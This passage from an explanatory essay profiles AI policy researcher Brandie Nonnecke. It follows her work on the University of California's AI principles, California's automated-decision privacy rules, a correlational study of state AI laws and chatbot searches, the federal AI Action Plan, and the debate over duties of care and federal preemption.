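Nonnecke had a chance to apply some of these ideas at her own university. In August 2020 the University of California set up a working group of 32 faculty and staff from all ten campuses, with Nonnecke, Stuart Russell and the university's chief compliance officer, Alexander Bustamante, as co-chairs. The university published the group's final report, *Recommendations to Guide the University of California's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (University of California, 2021), in October 2021. Nonnecke led the writing and design, according to the acknowledgements.

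The group studied AI in the university's services, not in academic research. It interviewed dozens of people and surveyed technology officers, who worried about bias and wanted more oversight, particularly of purchasing, because most of the university's AI tools came from outside vendors. The survey was small, with respondents from seven campuses, two of their health systems and the president's office. The three campuses with no respondents, Davis, Irvine and San Francisco, all run hospitals.

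The group proposed eight principles:

1. appropriateness, which includes deciding whether to use AI at all
2. transparency
3. accuracy, reliability and safety
4. fairness and non-discrimination
5. privacy and security
6. human values
7. shared benefit and prosperity
8. accountability

The four recommendations matter more than the principles, since most organisations could agree to a list like this. The group recommended that the university build the principles into purchasing and oversight, set up a council on each campus, assess risks both before buying a tool and while using it, and list the riskier tools in public databases. An entry might state who made a tool, what it is for, its known risks and how someone can contest its decisions. The group also wanted training for purchasing staff.

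One of its health examples shows what such training would have to cover. A widely used program estimated patients' medical needs from the cost of their care. Because Black patients received less care for the same illness, they looked healthier than they were, and the program underserved them. A buyer who checked only whether the program predicted costs accurately might have approved it, so the buyer also had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

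Michael Drake, then president of the University of California, adopted the principles and recommendations on 6 October 2021. Nonnecke told McMillan, a writer for the university's newsroom, that institutions often bought AI tools ad hoc, without systematically checking whether they were fair or reliable. The university created a standing AI Council, which she joined. According to the CITRIS Policy Lab's *UC AI Council*, the council's tasks include supporting training, developing risk assessments and advising on what to put in a public database. By September 2024 the university had a website with training, tools and guidance on assessing risk. There is solid evidence that the university adopted the process, but this evidence doesn't show that any campus has rejected a tool because of it.

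### Advice for libraries

In her June 2025 interview with Publishers Weekly, Nonnecke applied the university's first principle to libraries. She suggested that when a vendor promises its tool will make up for a staff shortage, librarians ask whether the underlying process is simply outdated. For example, a library might want a chatbot because many people phone to ask how to renew a book. If the renewal page is hard to find, moving a button may be cheaper and work better.

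If the library does need AI, she recommended buying it together with other libraries and making disclosure a condition of the sale. She said the University of California had done this by combining the purchasing power of its ten campuses, but she did not name a vendor or describe what the vendor had disclosed. She also told the magazine that vendors need libraries more than libraries need them. That is plausible for a company that sells catalogue software, but much less so for a large AI developer, since even a group of libraries may be a small customer. Even with little bargaining power, libraries that buy together can share the cost of an expert who understands what the vendor discloses.

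She told the magazine that Berkeley was the first higher education institution to implement its own responsible AI strategy. In 2021 she had made the safer claim that the University of California was "one of the first".

### Voluntary standards and unreliable audits

An AI company can ignore the Berkeley profile without penalty. The Berkeley team calls it "soft law", a set of norms that companies have some incentive to follow and that regulators can draw on when they write binding rules. The team did not think this was enough, and in its article for Tech Policy Press it called for mandatory standards for developers of general-purpose models and for regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them.

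It would be hard to measure the profile's influence by checking which developers comply with it. Barrett and colleagues based parts of it on what leading companies already did, such as OpenAI's 2019 list of ways people might misuse its GPT-2 model. A company could therefore match much of the guidance without changing anything in response.

Nonnecke has had doubts for years about using audits to check compliance. In 2022 she and Dawson saw promise in one early certification programme, but they warned that certifiers could wrongly pass or fail systems. Self-assessment creates a conflict of interest, while independent assessment is expensive and qualified assessors are scarce. They proposed a compromise in which companies could assess themselves, but certain violations would trigger an independent audit, and people harmed by a system could prompt an investigation.

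Nonnecke was still sceptical of auditors when she testified in Sacramento in 2024, and a year later she told Publishers Weekly that there were no standards for what an outside audit, certification or licence should involve. Her objection also applies to her own proposals, since the value of an independent audit triggered by a violation depends on the criteria the auditor uses.

Agencies may not complete impact assessments even when they are compulsory. Since 2020, Canada has required federal agencies to fill out an impact questionnaire before they develop an automated decision system, with stricter safeguards for higher scores. Nonnecke and Dawson found that agencies had completed and published few of these questionnaires, and reported criticism that the government had failed to enforce the rule.

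Buyers can partly get around this by writing a voluntary standard into a contract and refusing to pay if the vendor breaks it. The Berkeley profile includes NIST's suggestion that contracts let the buyer evaluate a vendor's AI processes. In the library interview, Nonnecke asked who is responsible if a tool that passed an audit still causes harm. The buyer and vendor can agree in the contract who will cover the buyer's losses, but a patient or job applicant harmed by the tool is not a party to that agreement and would still have to rely on the law.

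## State and federal AI law

California began regulating parts of AI years before ChatGPT was released. Its 2018 Bots Disclosure Act made it illegal to use an undisclosed bot to influence a sale or a vote, and by 2019 legislators were considering bills on political deepfakes and on facial recognition in police body cameras. In *Here's how California is approaching the ethics of AI*, Nonnecke and Newman (2019) wanted the state to lead but warned that ill-conceived laws would do more harm than good, especially if other governments copied them. Commentators had complained that the bot law was unclear about what counted as a bot and who had to find the malicious ones, and a bill in Congress already took much the same approach as that law.

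They also expected a federal backlash. The federal government was trying to revoke California's power to set stricter emission standards, and federal efforts to preempt the California Consumer Privacy Act had begun before it took effect.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of advanced models to send the state attorney general their plans for preventing catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A state working group later drafted a report on how to govern such models. Nonnecke was one of the draft's first reviewers, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab affiliates review state's AI working report*, and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), names her. Her role as a reviewer is not evidence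 of her views on the report or on SB 1047.

### Rules for automated decisions

Nonnecke's positions on California's privacy rules are much clearer, because she helped adopt them. When she joined the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2025, it was finishing rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. The rules would give people the right to learn how software had reached a significant decision about them, such as whether to offer them a loan or a job, and in some cases to opt out.

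The board had already agreed to narrow the package before she first discussed it on 1 May. Staff estimated that the automated-decision rules would now apply to at most about 10 per cent of the companies subject to the state's privacy law, mainly because the board had dropped behavioural advertising. First-year costs for the whole package fell by about 64 per cent, according to the transcript of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board Meeting* (2025).

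Nonnecke concentrated on the risk assessments. When she asked about them, staff confirmed that companies could do them entirely in-house and would not have to publish them, and that regulators would see a full assessment only if they asked for it. She worried that companies would be "writing the exam by which they're graded". Staff replied that an executive would have to vouch for the company's annual filing, and that the agency could demand the full report and penalise violations.

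The executive's signature offers little protection because the annual filing covers details such as how many assessments the company did and what types of personal information they involved. An executive could truthfully certify twelve assessments even if all of them were worthless. The power to demand a report is more useful, but the agency has to know which companies to ask.

Nonnecke wanted someone other than the companies to define an adequate assessment, and she drew the board's attention to three bills. SB 813 would create a panel of different interest groups to give guidance. AB 1405 would set qualifications for AI auditors, much as she had suggested to the Assembly a year earlier. The federal VET AI Act would have NIST write standards for outside assessors. She also had some sympathy for businesses, which she said might have to rely on an assessor without knowing whether the assessor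 was diligent, and might be confused about which of several overlapping rules applied to them.

Nonnecke also raised a concern about SB 468, which would require companies that use high-risk AI to protect the personal information it handles. She said the bill seemed to leave out the state, which also builds such systems for housing, education, health care and criminal justice. If California bought a system, the vendor would have to comply, but a system the state built itself would not be covered. She still seconded the motion to support the bill, and the board approved the motion 4–0. The board made its support conditional on the agency receiving enforcement powers, but did not ask the legislature to close the gap.

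The board adopted the whole package unanimously in July 2025. Nonnecke voted for it but objected to how long businesses would have to submit their audits. "Three years seems like a pretty long time," she said, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*.

Delay does postpone some of the benefits. In May, staff had estimated that phasing in the cybersecurity audits would produce about 27 per cent of the expected reduction in cybercrime in the first year and 68 per cent in the second. But another board member, Drew Liebert, had already proposed an earlier deadline for the largest companies and then dropped the idea after a colleague persuaded him that companies could not hire an auditor until they knew exactly what the auditor had to check. For smaller companies, which would have until 2029 or 2030, the better argument for waiting is that there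 may not be enough auditors.

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, made the more serious complaint that the final rules cover only software that replaces a human decision, whereas earlier drafts covered software that "facilitates" one. The group feared that companies would escape the rules by having a person approve whatever the software recommended. TechEquity, another advocacy group, cited the insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim and denied more than 300,000.

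Under the May draft, a 1.2-second human review should not have been enough. The reviewer had to understand the software's output, weigh it with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision, and nobody can understand and weigh the output that quickly. The agency would still have to find out how long the reviews took, which is difficult if it sees risk assessments only on request. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *A new era of privacy enforcement* (2025), although the May draft gave businesses until 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

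### Do state laws encourage people to use AI?

In the spring of 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote to the House to oppose this moratorium, and the Senate later removed it, according to the agency's July transcript (2025). Separately, Nonnecke wrote a short paper for ARI in June on whether state laws put people off AI.

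*State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools* (Nonnecke, 2025) compares the number of AI laws in effect in each state with how often people there searched Google for three chatbots. The law counts come from a tracker run by the law firm Orrick, and the search figures come from Google Trends. The search figures measure a chatbot's share of all searches in a state, so California does not score higher merely because more people live there. The state with the largest share scores 100, and a state with half that share scores 50.

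States with more laws tended to have more searches. The correlation was 0.42 for ChatGPT, 0.46 for Gemini and 0.45 for Claude, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the relationship accounts for:

- ChatGPT: 0.42² ≈ 0.18
- Gemini: 0.46² ≈ 0.21
- Claude: 0.45² ≈ 0.20

The number of laws therefore accounts for about a fifth of the differences between states in searches. The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because two unrelated quantities would show a correlation as strong as 0.42 across 50 states only about twice in a thousand tries. However, the three results are not independent, because they use the same count of laws and people who search for one chatbot probably search for others.

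The paper concludes that state legislation "does not hinder" interest in these tools and may help drive it. The data cannot establish either claim, because correlation does not prove causation. Two years earlier, Nonnecke and her co-authors had similarly warned the European Commission that records of heavy social media use and depression could not show whether one caused the other.

Here the most obvious alternative explanation is the kind of people who live in each state. The Brookings Institution has found that younger, wealthier states legislate more on AI, and young, well-paid people are probably also more likely to try a chatbot. Suppose we combined youth and wealth into a single score, and that this score had a correlation of 0.65 with the number of laws and 0.65 with searches. (These figures are invented.) Even if the laws had no effect on anyone, laws and searches would have a correlation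 of

*0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42*

This is the figure the paper reports for ChatGPT.

Causation could also run the other way, with legislators passing AI laws because their constituents already use AI. Of the possible reasons Nonnecke lists for the pattern, only public trust that comes from clear rules is an effect of the laws. The others are better digital infrastructure, a more active technology sector, and more AI in schools and public services.

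The measurements are also crude. A narrow law on deepfakes counts as much as a broad one on discrimination. Searches are a reasonable measure of curiosity, but a regular user may open the app without searching for it, and someone who has just read about a lawsuit may search for ChatGPT and never use it. A better test would compare how use changed in a state that passed a major law and in a similar state that did not.

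The paper still shows that people in states with AI laws haven't visibly turned away from the technology. But it can't rule out that the laws held interest below what it would otherwise have been. It also has little bearing on the main economic argument against state laws, which concerns the cost to companies that build AI. Searches for ChatGPT in Colorado could stay high even if a small developer there were struggling with its legal bills.

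### The White House's AI Action Plan

The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Nonnecke approved of most of it in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, and thought many of its provisions were part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. She praised its investment in interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, because even a model's creators often cannot explain what it does. She considered this a national security risk if the military or intelligence services depend on these models. She also welcomed the plan's tests for whether models could help design biological or chemical weapons.

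She compared the plan's wider programme of AI evaluations to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. The comparison is generous to the plan, because the FDA can keep a drug off the market, whereas the testbeds and guidelines she describes would not by themselves stop a company from releasing a model.

She supported stronger enforcement of existing export controls and closing their loopholes, but was concerned that the plan also promoted sales of other American technology, potentially including Nvidia's H20 chips. These chips are very good at running trained models, so selling them could help China use AI more widely even if it could not buy the best chips for training.

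She objected mainly to two provisions that she thought would politicise AI policy. The first would let the White House budget office limit AI-related funding for states with "onerous" AI rules. Nonnecke argued that funding should be based on technical merit and community need, and that this provision might punish states for protecting safety or civil rights. Federal money often comes with conditions, but "onerous" is so vague that a state could not be sure which of its laws put its funding at risk. When Congress used highway funds to push states into raising the drinking age to 21, every state knew what the condition required.

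Under the other provision, federal agencies would buy large language models only from developers who could show that their systems were "objective" and free from "top-down ideological bias". Nonnecke saw some benefit in requiring developers to disclose prompts, specifications and test results, but she feared that officials could use the loose wording to exclude companies they disliked or to discourage legitimate safeguards. Two officials could easily disagree about whether the same answer about immigration was biased, so the disclosure requirement would probably work better without the test of objectivity.

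### From voluntary commitments to a duty of care

In 2024, while still at Berkeley, Nonnecke called for enforcing the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made. The Federal Trade Commission offers a practical way to do this, because it can act against a company that deceives the public about what it does. However, such enforcement covers only what companies have promised, and a company that expects it may promise less next time.

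Nonnecke wants a legal obligation to protect children. In 2026, she and Allie Maloney, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wrote ARI's *The recent legal victories against Big Tech are promising, but not enough* in response to two jury verdicts against Meta. A California jury found that Meta had designed its products negligently and that the design was a substantial factor in causing harm. A New Mexico jury found that the company had broken state consumer law by failing to build adequate safeguards against the grooming and exploitation of minors.

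Both cases depended on the design of the product. This matters because platforms usually defend themselves with the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Some courts have accepted that a recommender system is a form of editorial judgement and dismissed claims based on it. Others have let claims about harmful design go ahead, including in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI.

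Nonnecke and Maloney argue that families should not have to depend on such unpredictable rulings, which take years and may be overturned on appeal. They want Congress to impose a duty of care on both platforms and AI developers, which would legally require them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to minors. When they wrote, the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act contained such a duty, but the House version did not. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the bill's sponsor, had also proposed a broader AI framework with a similar duty for chatbot developers.

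Suppose a platform knows that autoplay keeps many 13-year-olds awake. Today a family has to sue after the harm is done and persuade a court that autoplay is a defective feature rather than protected speech. Under a duty of care, the company would have to act beforehand, such as by switching autoplay off for children at night.

The statute would settle whether the company owes children a duty, but courts would still have to decide what counts as "reasonable", often years later. Congress also cannot override the First Amendment by statute, as it can Section 230, so some uncertainty would remain. Platforms might also hide lawful material from teenagers to avoid liability, such as discussions of depression that some teenagers find helpful. Limiting the duty to design features such as autoplay would reduce that risk.

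Nonnecke and Maloney also complain that platforms, unlike makers of cars and toys, face no national safety standards and no mandatory testing before launch. A general duty of care would not create either. Congress would have to require the tests separately or give a regulator the power to require them.

### One national rule or fifty state laws

In December 2025, after the moratorium's defeat, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The argument about preemption has continued through 2026 over proposals that include the Great American AI Act.

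The case for a single national rule is strong, and Nonnecke's own record provides some of the best evidence for it. She and Newman noted in 2019 that California's bot law applied to companies in other states and countries, which had to write special standards for Californians or change their practices everywhere. When a company does the latter, California's legislators are in effect making rules for Texans, who cannot vote them out. If two states make contradictory demands, no single product can satisfy both. Many start-ups can't afford the lawyers that large companies can hire to handle these problems.

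California's privacy agency ran into the same problem while Nonnecke was on its board. Its staff modelled their risk assessment partly on Colorado's so that companies could reuse their work, but state administrative law prevented them from simply accepting a Colorado assessment. They could only give an example of how a company might fill the gaps. Even within California, several pending bills overlapped with the agency's rules and gave enforcement to different officials. One board member asked how a business was supposed to know where to find the rules.

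These are good reasons for Congress to write a national standard, but much weaker reasons for the House's moratorium, which would have suspended state laws for a decade without putting comparable protections in their place. Uniformity does not help a job applicant rejected by a biased program if there are no rules. As an institution, ARI follows this reasoning and opposes preemption until strong federal safeguards exist. In her signed work for the group, Nonnecke argues more narrowly that regulation can coexist with wide use of AI, that the federal government should not punish states through their funding, and that Congress should protect minors.

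The harder disagreement is over whether states could go further once Congress passes real safeguards. A federal law could set a minimum and let states add to it, much as California's privacy statute lets the legislature strengthen its protections. States could then respond quickly to new harms, but companies would still face different rules in different places. If the law instead set a maximum, companies would get the uniformity they want, but everyone would be limited to the protections Congress could agree on, perhaps for many years, in a field that changes every few months.

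A federal maximum is easier to defend for technical matters on which states have little reason to differ, such as the format of a risk assessment, than for protections against unforeseen harms. In their article, Nonnecke and Maloney do not say whether their duty of care should be a maximum. If it were, a state that wanted to require safety tests for children's chatbots might have to wait for Congress.
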